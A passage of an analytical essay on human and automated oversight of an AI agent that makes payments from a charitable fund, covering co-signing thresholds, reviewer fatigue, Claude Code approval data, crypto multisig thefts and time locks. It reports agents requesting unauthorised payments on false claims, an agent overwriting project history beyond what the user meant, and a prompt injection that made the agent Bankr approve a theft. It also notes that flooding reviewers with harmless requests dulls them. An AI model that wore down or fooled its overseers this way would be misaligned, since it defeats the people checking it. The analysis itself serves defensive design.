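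The fund's pause power could make the 2-of-3 rule much stronger. In 28.8 of the 35.2 percentage points of missed harm, one guardian has spotted the problem but the other two have signed. That guardian can pause the agent for 72 hours and show the others what they missed. If this always worked, missed harm would fall to 6.4%. It would also delay about 24% of good payments, the share that exactly one guardian wrongly objects to. And the third guardian would have to read the request after two signatures had already approved it, which many people wouldn't bother to do.

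### When sharing the job makes people careless

The calculation assumes that guardians check as carefully in a group as they would alone. If each one instead relaxes because others are checking, and misses 60% of harmful payments rather than 40%, the 2-of-2 rule passes 36% of harmful payments. That is little better than the 40% one careful guardian would pass, and the rule still refuses 19% of good payments. The 2-of-3 rule passes 64.8% of harmful payments, more than the 60% one careless guardian would pass. A majority vote amplifies whatever most voters tend to do, so when each guardian misses more than half of the harmful payments, three voting together miss even more.

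The 60% is only an assumption, but security researchers take the problem seriously. After the 11 September 2001 attacks, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear sites. Scott Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) explained why more guards might produce less security. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* (2008) lists Sagan's three mechanisms as common-mode error, social shirking and overcompensation.

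Social shirking is the relaxation just described. Overcompensation means taking bigger risks because the safeguards feel strong. For example, the fund's operator might raise the agent's limit for payments without a co-signature now that guardians are in place.

A common-mode error defeats several safeguards at once. Suppose 30% of harmful payments are disguised well enough to fool every guardian, and each guardian independently misses a seventh of the rest. Each still misses 40% overall, as before, but the 2-of-2 rule now lets through 31.4% of harmful payments instead of 16%. Adding more guardians could not bring that figure below 30%. The fund's three guardians could easily make the same errors if they all read the same one-page summary from the agent.

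Ghaffarzadegan simulated a simple security system with increasing numbers of guards, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. A simulation can show that the hypothesized mechanisms could make a system worse, but not how often they do so at real nuclear plants, let alone among an AI agent's guardians.

### Two nurses and one dose

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check a risky medicine before a patient gets it. The second nurse's role is much like a co-signer's, and researchers have counted the errors.

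Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, reviewed thirteen studies and found insufficient evidence that two checks lead to fewer errors than one. They rated only three as good. One of those found fewer errors with double-checking, another found no significant difference, and the third measured only whether nurses followed the procedure. None of the thirteen measured harm to patients.

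A 2018 simulation by Douglass and colleagues is the most useful of these studies for assessing guardians, because the researchers planted the errors and so knew what there was to catch. They randomly assigned 43 pairs of emergency and intensive-care nurses to give a simulated patient either insulin, which required a double check, or midazolam, a sedative that required only a single check. Each scenario contained a wrong drug and a wrong dose.

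| Planted error | Caught with a single check | Caught with a double check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drug | 54% | 100% |
| Wrong dose | 9% | 33% |

Double-checking seems to have helped, although nurses may just be warier of insulin. Every pair in the double-check group did the check as instructed, but two-thirds of them still missed the wrong dose. Nurses can see a wrong drug on the label, but they need to do some arithmetic to spot a wrong dose. Another team watched 2,000 doses in a children's hospital, where nurses did at least 90% of the required double checks at 11 of 15 steps, but only 30% at the dose calculation. Guardians may similarly compare account numbers faithfully but skip the harder question of whether a clinic with two nurses could have treated 9,000 patients.

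The trials on real wards are harder to interpret. In a 1992 Australian trial of 129,234 doses by Kruse and colleagues, errors fell from 2.98 per 1,000 doses with single checks to 2.12 with double checks, or about one fewer error per 1,160 doses. But errors fell on all the wards during the trial, and for some types of error the researchers relied on staff to report their own mistakes. A later trial of insulin injections counted errors from anonymous self-reports in the double-check group and from medical records in the other, which probably made double-checking look more effective. Even so, the difference was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for some nurses giving many of the injections.

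Observers at a Finnish hospital watched 1,058 doses being given, and the odds of an error were 56% lower when the dose was double-checked. Nurses who double-check may also be more careful in other ways, so the check itself may not explain the whole difference.

Another set of observations, from twelve rural American hospitals, suggests that a machine may do some of this checking better. Nine of 10 errors reached the patient when nurses double-checked, 16 of 23 when one nurse checked, and 4 of 12 when the nurse scanned a bar code. The samples are tiny, and Koyama and colleagues rated the study as poor. Still, the result fits the earlier suggestion that software, rather than guardians, should confirm facts such as a clinic's licence.

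Some second checks catch no errors. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes staged emergencies in which 29 errors were still catchable when the nurses came to double-check, but all 29 reached the patient. In 14 of these cases, the nurses went over the faulty step together and didn't notice the error.

One likely reason is that the second nurse often doesn't make a separate judgement. In an independent check, each nurse works out the dose without hearing the other's answer. In a "primed" check, the first nurse says something like "ten milligrams, yes?" and the second agrees. Koyama and colleagues found only three studies that reported whether and how they distinguished independent checks from primed ones. They also cite research in which the checking became automatic, each nurse relied on the other, and junior nurses were unwilling to correct senior ones. Another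 review, *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, adds frequent interruptions, heavy workloads and a belief that the check isn't necessary. It also warns that a record of a completed check doesn't prove that anyone thought about it.

The Institute for Safe Medication Practices agrees in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers* that good studies are scarce, but recommends that hospitals keep using independent double checks "judiciously". That seems right as far as it goes, because weak evidence of a benefit isn't evidence of no benefit, and the planted-error study suggests that a second person can catch some errors. The lesson for guardians is to keep each one's decision hidden until the others have decided, because a guardian who can see two signatures is already primed to sign.

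### How often do people approve what an agent asks?

People checking a machine's work are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without looking for reasons to doubt it. The best figures on AI agents come from Claude Code, an agent from the AI company Anthropic that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. By default, it used to ask permission before running a command or changing a file.

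Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Its earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because even a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of the requests if 97% were harmless.

Many users also reduce the number of requests they see. By June 2026, about half the users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks switched off.

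Users approve more actions automatically as they gain experience. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported Anthropic's finding that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Over the same span, the share of the agent's steps that users interrupt rises from about 5% to 9%. Anthropic interprets this as users switching from approving each step to watching for problems. In the fund's terms, they move from co-signing to pausing. That can work for software, where people can often restore an earlier version, but it is a poor way to supervise payments to strangers.

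To measure how often people miss dangerous requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% among testers who had already seen 50 or more requests.

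If the fund's guardians performed like these testers, and their mistakes were unrelated, a 2-of-3 rule would let through 95% of harmful payments, rising to 99% after 50 requests.

Guardians may do better than the testers, who were trying to get a coding task done in a practice environment with nothing of their own at stake. A guardian's only task is to review the request, and real money depends on it. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was about to replace most of these requests with an automated check. But Anthropic would have to be very wrong for the basic conclusion to change, and the fall from 17% to 5% is what one would expect of anyone who approves fifty requests in a row.

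### Can a person and a language model cover for each other?

In *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026* (2026), Vitalik Buterin proposes pairing a human reviewer with a language model. He describes an AI assistant that can read his messages and write to him freely, but needs his confirmation to write to anyone else. For a cryptocurrency wallet, he suggests letting the assistant spend up to $100 a day without confirmation. Riskier actions would need approval from both the person and the model, and the person could overrule the model only after a delay or some extra trouble.

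He reasons that people get distracted and don't study databases of past scams, while language models make their own mistakes and are vulnerable to attacks written specially for them. He hopes the two "fail in distinct ways", so that one catches what the other misses. When he tested his own assistant by trying to have it send a scam email, the model refused the first time and warned him the second.

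Anthropic's experiment offers a way to test this, because an automated checker judged the same 1,053 dangerous commands as the human testers. It blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Anthropic reports that the checker blocked 800 commands that the humans approved, and that the humans blocked 6 that it allowed. The rest follows by subtraction:

| | Human refused | Human approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
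| Checker blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Checker allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The checker alone would have stopped 89.0% of the commands. Requiring approval from the human reviewers as well would have raised that only slightly, to 89.6% (943 commands).

If the humans' mistakes had been unrelated to the checker's, they would have refused their usual 13.6% of the 116 commands that the checker allowed, or about 16, but they refused only 6. The humans and the checker therefore failed together somewhat more often than chance would predict, perhaps because some dangerous commands look harmless to everyone. This is evidence against Buterin's premise, though only for tired reviewers and one kind of command.

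A human might add far more protection, even without being better than the model, but only if they paid attention. One who caught 60% of what the checker missed would cut the share of harmful actions that got through from 11% to 4.4%.

There is also some reason to think that people and models can fail differently. Anthropic looked at cases where an earlier version of the checker had let an agent go too far. Usually the checker had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), and the agent would overwrite the project's history. The user knows whether they meant that, but an outside guardian is in roughly the same position as the checker unless the guardian asks someone.

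The earlier tests also show the downside of making a checker stricter. The checker uses a quick filter that tends towards blocking, then a slower step that reconsiders whatever the filter blocked.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real cases of an agent going too far that got through |
|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

With one harmful action in ten and the same values as before, the quick filter alone is worth 7.9 and both stages together are worth 8.1. But if the loss from a harmful action is more than about 70, instead of the 50 assumed here, the quick filter alone is better. A checker for grocery orders should therefore have different settings from one for bank transfers. The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true figure could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

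The checker sees what the user asked for and what the agent is trying to do, but not the agent's explanations, because a persuasive agent could talk it into a bad decision. It performed worse when Anthropic let it read the agent's messages and the results of the agent's commands. Withholding explanations would be worth copying for human guardians, and the fund's approval app could do this until a guardian had made an initial judgement.

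A model might also make its human partner less careful. A guardian who sees "approved by the safety model" on a request is likely to approve it too, so the human review adds little to the model's. It would be better to hide the model's verdict until the guardian has decided. The three guardians should also use models from different companies, since a trick that works on one copy of a model will probably work on the others.

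Anthropic had Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attack its AI checker with realistic examples, and the share that got past it fell from 12% to 7% after improvements. In another test, none of 720 attempts to hijack the agent with hidden instructions succeeded with the checker on, but only 0.09% succeeded with it off, so the result reflects the agent's own resistance more than the checker's effect. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes.

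### Does a signature threshold change how an AI agent behaves?

An agent that knows it needs two valid signatures might stop requesting payments that don't have them. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this with simulated office tasks in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* In a typical case, an AI agent receives a message saying that someone has approved a $100 expense claim. In half of the cases, the official records show no such approval, but the agent can't see them. It can request the payment, take a safe step such as asking for confirmation, or do nothing. If it requests the payment, separate software checks the signatures.

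The researchers also varied how many signers an attacker controlled. The next table shows how often two models requested a payment that nobody had really approved. "Two required" means that two particular signers must both agree.

| Model | Rule | No signers compromised | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | One signer | 0% | 40% | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Two required | 0% | 0% | 33.3% |
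| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2-of-3 | 0% | 0% | 3.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | One signer | 50% | 66.7% | 73.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | Two required | 50% | 63.3% | 70% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 2-of-3 | 40% | 46.7% | 73.3% |

Claude requested no payment until the attacker controlled enough signers to produce a valid approval, as a designer would hope. However, its 3.3% under the 2-of-3 rule is weak evidence of good judgement, because it requested almost no payments at all, including only 0.8% of those that people really had approved. Nemotron requested payments in 40% to 50% of cases even when no signer was compromised and a valid approval of a false claim was impossible.

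A threshold reliably raises the number of signers who must wrongly approve a payment before the money moves, but it doesn't reliably make an agent more careful. In another experiment, the agents had invalid approvals. Nemotron and Llama 4 Maverick requested the payment more than half the time, GPT-5.4 did so 0.8% of the time, and Claude never did. The software blocked all of these payments, as its design guaranteed. After 257 refusals, the researchers showed the agent the correct records, and it chose a safe step every time. An enforcement point that explains a refusal may therefore prevent a second bad request, though the researchers didn't test what the agents would do without the correct records.

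Another result supports thresholds less strongly than it appears to. Llama made no false payments when the attacker controlled too few signers to meet the threshold, and made them in 100% of cases when the attacker controlled enough. But Llama was the only model to pass a preliminary test that partly screened for the expected behaviour. In a separate experiment, it chose to act on 98.3% of false claims that had no signature.

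The agents' suggestibility should also worry anyone who plans to use a language model as a guardian. Nemotron acted on 50% of false claims when the messages were unsigned, none when they displayed a verified identity, and 83.3% when they carried extra data irrelevant to authority. It acted on true claims at almost the same rates, so these details changed how willing it was to act without helping it tell true claims from false ones. Zhu and colleagues tested the models as agents. The same models might do better as reviewers, but a designer should test that before relying on one.

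None of this measures how well the signers judge. In Zhu and colleagues' framework, honest signers never approve an unsupported false claim, but the Claude Code testers, who were presumably honest, approved dangerous commands 86% of the time. At the enforcement point, a signature from a guardian who didn't read the request has the same effect as one made with a stolen key. If two guardians are too tired to check a payment to a sham clinic, their signatures are enough to approve it.

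### Which requests should reach the guardians?

A guardian has limited attention, so the designer has to decide which actions need it. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, recommend sorting actions into three groups: those the system always blocks, those it always allows, and the rest, which go to a person. They sort actions by how reversible they are and how much damage they could do.

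Anthropic sorts Claude Code's actions in a similar way. The agent can read files and edit those in its own project without a check, because users can review and reverse the edits. An automated checker examines riskier actions, such as running commands or contacting outside services. It passes the decision to a person only after it has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic has since added a category of actions that the checker should never approve, such as sending private data to an outsider.

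For the fund, the three groups might look like this:

- **Always blocked:** payments to anyone on a sanctions list, or to a clinic without a licence.
- **Always allowed:** small repeat payments to clinics that the guardians have already approved, up to a monthly total.
- **Sent to the guardians:** large payments, first payments to a new clinic, and changes to a clinic's bank account.

A new bank account belongs in the last group even when the next payment is small, because a thief who redirects a clinic's grants to that account will also collect every later payment.

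Guardians could also approve plans rather than single payments. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, but only 3% of individual permission requests. Many of the plan rejections are probably about taste rather than safety, but they suggest that users are at least reading the plans. The fund's agent could submit a monthly list of grants for discussion, then ask for signatures only on large payments and on anything that departs from the list. Approving the list shouldn't replace those signatures, because a guardian needs to sign the exact payment.

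The number of requests also needs a limit. If reviewers stop paying attention after 50 requests, an agent trying to get a bad payment approved can send 50 harmless ones first, and so can a thief with its key. The enforcement point could pass on at most five requests a day and hold the rest, and two guardians could move an emergency request to the front of the queue. If more than five a day regularly need review, the fund should recruit more guardians and divide the requests among panels of three, because asking the same three people to read faster would bring back the attention problem.

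Finally, the fund can measure how often its guardians miss harmful requests. As in Anthropic's experiment, it could occasionally slip in a fake request for a sham clinic, which the enforcement point would never pay, and record who signs. The guardians should know that such tests happen but not when. Twenty tests a year would easily distinguish a guardian who misses 40% from one who misses 90%, but not from one who misses 50%. If all three guardians get the same tests, the fund can also see how often they miss the same ones, and therefore whether a second signature is worth the wait.

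## What happens when a guardian is compromised?

A thief who steals one guardian's key cannot use it to take the charitable fund's money. Even with all three guardians' keys, he would have to wait for the agent to propose a payment. But with just one key, he could pause the agent within seconds.

### What is one stolen key worth?

A thief can use a stolen signature if they can also make the agent propose a bad payment. Attackers manipulated an AI agent called Bankr in a similar way in May 2026, according to CryptoPotato's *Crypto Hacks Drain $1.1B in First Half of 2026*. They used a prompt injection (text that an agent mistakes for instructions) to make it approve an unauthorised transaction of about $216,000.

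If a thief fooled the fund's agent in this way and also held one guardian's key, only one of the other two guardians would have to sign. Suppose, as before, that each guardian misses 40% of harmful payments. At least one of the two would then sign 64% of the time (1 − 0.6 × 0.6), whereas three honest guardians would let through 35.2% of harmful payments. A guardian who noticed the problem could still pause the agent.

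The thief could also refuse every payment. Both of the other guardians would then have to approve each one, and 19% of good payments would fail instead of 2.8%. The fund might take months to notice, because a guardian who always refuses may just seem strict.

With two keys, the thief can approve anything the agent proposes, block every large payment, and pause the agent for longer than 72 hours.

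### How likely are two guardians to fall together?

Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of compromising each guardian in a given year, and that success against one has no bearing on the others. The chance that at least one of the three falls is:

1 − 0.95³ = 14.3%

The chance that at least two fall is:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.7%

A malicious pause is therefore about 20 times as likely as a pair of stolen signatures.

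Now add a 2% chance each year of a shared failure that exposes all three guardians at once, such as a flaw in an approval app they all use. The chance of losing at least two becomes:

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.00725 = 2.7%

Over ten years, that adds up to about 24%, compared with 7% without the shared failure. In about three-quarters of the years in which two guardians are compromised, the third is too, so no honest guardian is left to pause the agent.

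The next table compares several thresholds. The last column assumes that each guardian is unreachable 10% of the time, independently of the others.

| Rule | Enough guardians fall to approve a payment | The same, with a 2% shared failure | Too few guardians are reachable |
|---|---|---|---|
| One guardian | 5% | 6.9% | 10% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.7% | 2.7% | 2.8% |
| 3-of-3 | 0.01% | 2.0% | 27.1% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.1% | 2.1% | 0.9% |

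Once there is a shared failure, every threshold in the table leaves a risk of at least 2%. Moving from 2-of-3 to 3-of-5 reduces the risk from 2.7% to 2.1%, while keeping 2-of-3 and halving the shared risk reduces it to 1.7%. Adding two guardians also raises the chance that a thief gets at least one key that can pause the agent, from 14.3% to 22.6%.

A shared failure can also expose the agent. The earlier comparison of pauses assumed a 10% chance each year that a thief steals the agent's key. If that theft is unrelated to whatever compromises the guardians, then in 0.27% of years the thief gets everything needed to empty the fund, an expected loss of about $2,700 a year. If the shared failure exposes the agent too, those figures rise to about 2.1% of years and almost $21,000 a year. A guardian who runs an approval app on the agent's own server may therefore add very little protection.

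These rates are guesses, and a real fund's could easily be several times higher or lower. The comparison between them is more reliable, because even a small shared risk is larger than the chance of two separate accidents in the same year.

### Extortion with a stolen pause

An extortionist with a guardian's key could threaten to pause the agent the day before clinics pay their nurses. The guardians cannot pay him from the fund, and the core rules can forbid the agent from paying ransoms, so he would probably demand money from the operator or a clinic.

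An attacker with only one guardian's key has little leverage. He can prove he has it only by using it, which alerts the guardian, who can then cancel it. Meanwhile, the other two guardians can lift any pause he triggers. If each is reachable 90% of the time, independently of the other, both are reachable at once 81% of the time. Paying clinics a month in advance would weaken his threat further.

The fund could instead require two guardians for every pause. The chance that a thief could impose a pause in a given year would fall from 14.3% to 0.7%, but pauses in real emergencies would be slower. In the earlier example, letting one guardian act alone saved an expected $6,000 a year, so requiring two would be better only if a malicious pause cost more than about $44,000. A pause that briefly delays a grant is unlikely to cost that much, but one that closes a clinic could.

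With two stolen keys, the extortionist can hold the whole fund hostage, because under the fund's terms he can extend the pause and the one honest guardian cannot lift it. The fund can recover only if someone else replaces the compromised guardians while the agent remains paused, so the charter has to specify who can replace them.

### When signers fell together

The best records of signers failing together come from cryptocurrency companies, not AI agents with guardians. *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (2026), a study of four years of thefts, attributes 65.6% of losses in 2023, 74.6% in 2024 and 70.8% in 2025 to attacks on people rather than code.

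Early 2026 looks similar. CryptoPotato reports that the security company Blockaid counted $1.1 billion in losses in the first half of the year and attributed about $790 million to misuse of privileged keys. Nearly four in five attacks were on code, so attacks on keys were rarer but caused much larger losses. Blockaid sells a co-signing service, so it benefits from this conclusion. Neither count includes accounts that weren't robbed, so neither can show how likely a particular guardian is to be compromised.

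| Target | Date | Approvals needed | Loss | What the signers shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ronin | March 2022 | 5 of 9 | $615–624 million | One company controlled five of the signers |
| Harmony | June 2022 | 2 of 5 | About $100 million | Unclear |
| WazirX | July 2024 | 3 of the exchange's 5 signers, plus its custodian | About $235 million | The custodian's approval screen, according to WazirX |
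| Radiant | October 2024 | 3 of 11 | About $50 million | Infected computers and misleading approval screens |
| Bybit | February 2025 | 3 | $1.4–1.5 billion | The wallet supplier's website |
| Binance | October 2026 | Several holders of a split key | About $6.3 billion | The signing system |

Ronin and Harmony both lost money from bridges, which are services that move money between blockchains. At Ronin, five of nine validators had to approve a withdrawal. According to *Lessons Not Learned* (2026), a study of bridge thefts, the game company Sky Mavis held four of the keys and could also sign for a fifth validator under a permission that nobody had revoked. Breaking into that one company was therefore enough to approve a withdrawal. *Bridging the Cybersecurity Gap Between Web2 and Web3* (2026) similarly blames poor separation between the validators' systems.

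The same weakness appeared four years later at AFX Trade, a cryptocurrency trading service. It required two-thirds of its seven validators to agree, but *Lessons Not Learned* explains that AFX ran all seven itself and managed them through a single control system. In July 2026 an attacker used that system to take five keys, enough to meet the threshold.

Harmony's threshold was only two of five signers' keys, and the attackers "somehow obtained" at least two, according to *Hedge Funds on a Swamp* (2025). *Lessons Not Learned* describes the contract's threshold as two of four, which would make little difference.

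WazirX, an Indian exchange, relied on Liminal, a separate custody company, for final approval. WazirX reported that Liminal's screen displayed one transaction while WazirX's staff signed another. Liminal denied that its systems were at fault. In either case, several people and both companies approved the transaction that stole the funds. The exchange lost close to half its reserves, according to The Block's *Binance*.

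Radiant's eleven signers used their own devices, but only three had to approve a transaction. Radiant reported that malware had infected at least three developers' computers and that the developers' screens showed ordinary transactions while they signed harmful ones.

Bybit's signers also kept their keys. Attackers got into a developer's laptop at Safe, which supplied Bybit's wallet software, and altered the Safe website for two days, as The Hacker News' *Safe{Wallet} Confirms North Korean TraderTraitor Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025) recounts. The signers saw what looked like a routine transfer, but according to *Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise* (2026), they were approving a change that gave the attackers' code control of the wallet. *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* notes that auditors had checked the wallet's contract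 but not the interface through which people approved transactions.

The Bybit attack would have been harder against the fund in one respect, because the fund's guardians may co-sign payments but cannot replace the software that holds the money. An enforcement point that follows the terms would have rejected a request to replace that software, even if the request had every signature.

### The Binance theft of October 2026

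On 29 October 2026 attackers bypassed the key-holders and took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, in the largest cryptocurrency theft on record. In its first statement, *Security Incident Update*, Binance reported no evidence of a leaked private key.

The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) describes a months-long campaign. The attackers tricked employees into installing malware, used one of Binance's own AI tools to reach two more engineers' computers, and eventually got access to the system that signs transactions. Binance has not explained how they misused the AI tool.

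Binance splits its wallet keys among several holders, but thieves still stole money from it. The analysis firm TRM Labs concluded that the signing system itself signed the thieves' transfers, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Inside the Binance hack*. The thieves moved most of the money out in about 20 minutes. If the fund's guardians each hold a share of a key but let an automated service sign for them, whoever controls that service can sign for all of them.

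Splitting the key also slowed Binance's response. On Ethereum, the attackers had given their own program standing permission over one of Binance's wallets. Mynavi News' *Binance、約1兆円規模の暗号資産被害の手口を公表* (2026) explains that suspending withdrawals did not cancel this permission and that no key-holder could cancel it alone. Binance had to use a special procedure, and the permission ended at 00:10 UTC, nearly four hours after the main phase of the theft. A guardian's pause should therefore cover standing permissions as well as new payments, and a single guardian should be able to order it.

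Other organisations limited the damage by freezing or intercepting about $2.85 billion, according to The Block. Hindustan Times' *North Korea behind $6.3 billion Binance crypto theft* reports that TRM credits most of the freezes to the companies that issue the stolen currencies, and a smaller amount to Arbitrum's Security Council. The thieves hurried to exchange what they had for currencies that no issuer could freeze. A fund that pays through banks might also be able to recall some payments if it noticed the theft in time.

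### How different should the guardians be?

Guardians from different organisations would have prevented the failures at Ronin and AFX, where one company ran most or all of the signers. They might not have helped at Bybit, where the fault lay with a supplier. A research paper from Japan's financial regulator, the JFSA (2026), identifies outside suppliers as a growing source of trouble for exchanges and calls for controls beyond protecting signing keys.

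Each of the fund's guardians should have at least a separate device used only for approvals, and approval software that the other guardians don't use. Suppose each approval app has a 1% chance per year of a flaw that a thief exploits. If all three guardians use the same app, the fund has a 1% chance of losing all three. If each uses a different app, the chance of losing at least one rises to 3%, but the chance of losing two or more falls to about 0.03%. The fund would face more malicious pauses, but a thief would be far less likely to gain control of a majority of guardians, which is usually a good tradeoff.

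Giving guardians different tools costs money, though. Somebody has to write and maintain three apps, or at least find three suppliers who don't all depend on the same cloud company. Different tools also make it harder for guardians to help each other when one can't open a request.

A simpler option is a single independent check. *Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise* proposes signers that each work out what a transaction will do from the exact data they are about to sign, without relying on what a screen displays. They also track spending budgets and refuse to use an approval twice. Changes to the wallet's software must go through a separate process. This is fairly easy for the fund, since its payments all have the same form, but an agent that signs contracts or hires other agents would need software to interpret each kind of action.

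Adding more signers does not replace any of this. Chainflip, a currency exchange service, required 100 of its 150 validators to sign and changed the key every three days. White reports in *Chainflip loses $12 million to apparent key compromise* that it still lost about $12 million in a transaction signed with that key. Chainflip said it had found out how the key was exposed but did not publish the explanation. It seems unlikely that a thief broke into 100 separate validators.

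### Time locks and expiry dates

A time lock gives an honest guardian a chance to stop a payment that two compromised guardians have approved. In April 2026, Drift, a trading platform on the Solana blockchain, lost about $280 million after what it called a "rapid takeover" of its Security Council's powers (Garcia, 2026). The council needed only two of its five members to act, and Blockaid notes that its time lock was set to zero seconds. The theft took 12 minutes, according to CryptoPotato.

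BlockSec explains that two council members had signed harmful instructions in advance without understanding them, and the attacker kept these until the right moment. Ordinary Solana transactions expire after about 90 seconds, but these used a feature that keeps an approval valid indefinitely. An expiry date or a delay would have helped. A 24-hour time lock would have given the other three members a day to notice that somebody was replacing the council.

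They would also have had to check during the delay. Nobody noticed the Ronin theft for six days, so a one-day time lock would have expired well before anyone looked. And if a shared failure affects all three of the fund's guardians, none of them can use the delay. The fund could give a fourth person, perhaps the donors' auditor, a device from a different supplier and the power to pause but not to co-sign, though this would add another key that an extortionist could steal.

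The rule that any two guardians can lift a pause creates another gap. A thief with two guardians' keys and control of the agent could approve a $60,000 payment and lift the third guardian's pause as soon as it began. The fund could close this gap by letting two guardians restart everything except payments the third has specifically challenged, which would stay on hold for the full 72 hours. A malicious guardian could then delay particular grants for three days, but could not stop the rest if the other two objected.

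Delay can do harm when a clinic needs money after a flood. The fund could keep a small emergency budget with a one-hour time lock, and use a longer lock for new payees. It should not let guardians waive the delay by calling a payment urgent, because a thief with their keys would do the same.

### Spending caps

A cap on payouts limits the loss even when every signature is valid. If the fund pays out at most $100,000 a week, including small payments, a thief who controls the agent and two guardians can take no more than a tenth of the money in a week. If the theft were detected as quickly as Ronin's was, that would be the whole loss.

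Keeping money in separate wallets limited Binance's loss. The Block puts the loss at about 4.4% of the company's reserves, which the company could cover. Exchanges keep some money in wallets connected to the internet for daily withdrawals and the rest offline, and the thieves got into the connected wallets. The fund could also divide its money, with $100,000 in the account the agent uses and the rest in another account that refills it once a week.

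Caps do the most harm when needs are unpredictable. A fund that normally pays out $20,000 a week can operate under a limit of $100,000, but one that responds to epidemics may need most of its money within a few days. Somebody must be able to raise the cap, but if the agent and two guardians could raise it immediately, so could a thief who held their keys. The system should notify donors of each increase and delay it by at least a week. Any guardian should be able to lower the cap immediately for a limited time.

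### Who may replace a guardian?

A compromised guardian's key needs to be cancelled quickly, but appointing a replacement can take longer. A guardian who loses a phone should be able to cancel its key alone, using a code kept elsewhere. A thief who found the code could disable the guardian for a while but couldn't use it to approve payments. The threshold should stay at two, so that both remaining guardians must sign until a replacement arrives. If each is independently available 90% of the time, at least one would be unreachable 19% of the time, so large payments would often have to wait.

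Whoever appoints guardians can gain control of them. An operator who could replace all three at will might choose friends, leaving the fund without independent oversight. Letting the guardians choose one another fails if a thief obtains two keys, because the thief can then replace the third guardian. An agent that selected its own guardians could choose those most likely to approve its proposals.

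The fund could divide the job of replacing a guardian. An outside body named in the charter, such as a law firm, would propose a replacement, which would take effect after 14 days unless a current guardian or the operator objected. A court or arbitrator would settle any objection. The outside body could not sign payments or pause the agent, and could replace only one guardian in any 90 days. It would therefore need more than three months to install two guardians of its own, which would give the donors time to notice.

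That limit would be a problem if a shared failure compromised all three guardians. Replacing them one at a time would take more than six months, and the agent would probably be paused throughout. The charter could let a court approve all three replacements together. This would be slow and expensive, but the fund should rarely need it.

Replacing keys routinely reduces the total risk only modestly. If the fund changed every guardian's key each quarter, a thief would have to steal two in the same quarter. This would cut the independent risk from 0.7% to about 0.2% a year, but the total risk, which includes the shared failure, would fall only from 2.7% to 2.2%. Each change also gives an impostor a chance to pass off a false key as a guardian's new one.

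Replacing a key does not help if the attacker can deceive its new holder in the same way. Drift replaced its council on 27 March, shortly before the theft, apparently for ordinary reasons. According to Four Pillars, the attacker had begun preparing on 23 March and regained access to signers on the new council. Binance had the same problem after it detected the first intrusion in June. It replaced the engineer's device and credentials, but the attackers had already learned who his colleagues were.

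Old keys and permissions must also stop working. Ronin's fifth approval came from a permission that was no longer needed, and *Lessons Not Learned* traces a 2023 theft from another bridge, HECO, partly to an operator key that nobody had changed. The enforcement point should therefore keep one public list of valid keys and reject every other key, including any that a departed guardian left with an assistant.

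### Lost keys and silent guardians

Guardians are more likely to be unreachable than to be compromised by a thief. If each of three guardians is independently unavailable 10% of the time, at least two will be unreachable 2.8% of the time, which would delay large payments on about ten days a year.

Lost keys accumulate if nobody replaces them. Suppose each guardian has a 2% chance a year of permanently losing their key. After ten years, there is an 8.8% chance that at least two have lost their keys, in which case no large payment could ever go out. A guardian may not know that their key has stopped working, so the fund should ask each guardian to sign a harmless test message every month.

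A guardian could keep a spare key in a bank's safe-deposit box in case their phone breaks. But a thief could steal the spare, and the theft might go unnoticed for years. The spare should therefore work only after a public seven-day wait, during which the guardian can cancel it with the ordinary key.

The fund also needs a standby guardian, chosen in advance, in case a guardian dies or loses interest. If a guardian missed two monthly tests, the law firm could activate the standby. The missing guardian would have a week to object, in case a thief had blocked the test messages. During that week, the standby should be able to pause the agent but not co-sign its payments.

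If one guardian could approve payments whenever the other two were silent, a thief with one guardian's key could approve them by keeping the other two offline. That would be the risk of adopting a simpler rule with fewer delays.

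## What if the guardians collude?

Replacing a stolen key stops a thief, but not a guardian who sells their signature, because the same guardian would hold the new key. A paid signature also looks the same as an honest one at the enforcement point.

### Who might collude with whom?

Guardians can collude by refusing to use their powers. Two of the fund's three guardians could refuse to approve any large payment until the clinics hire a consulting firm that one of those guardians owns. The third guardian couldn't approve the payments alone.

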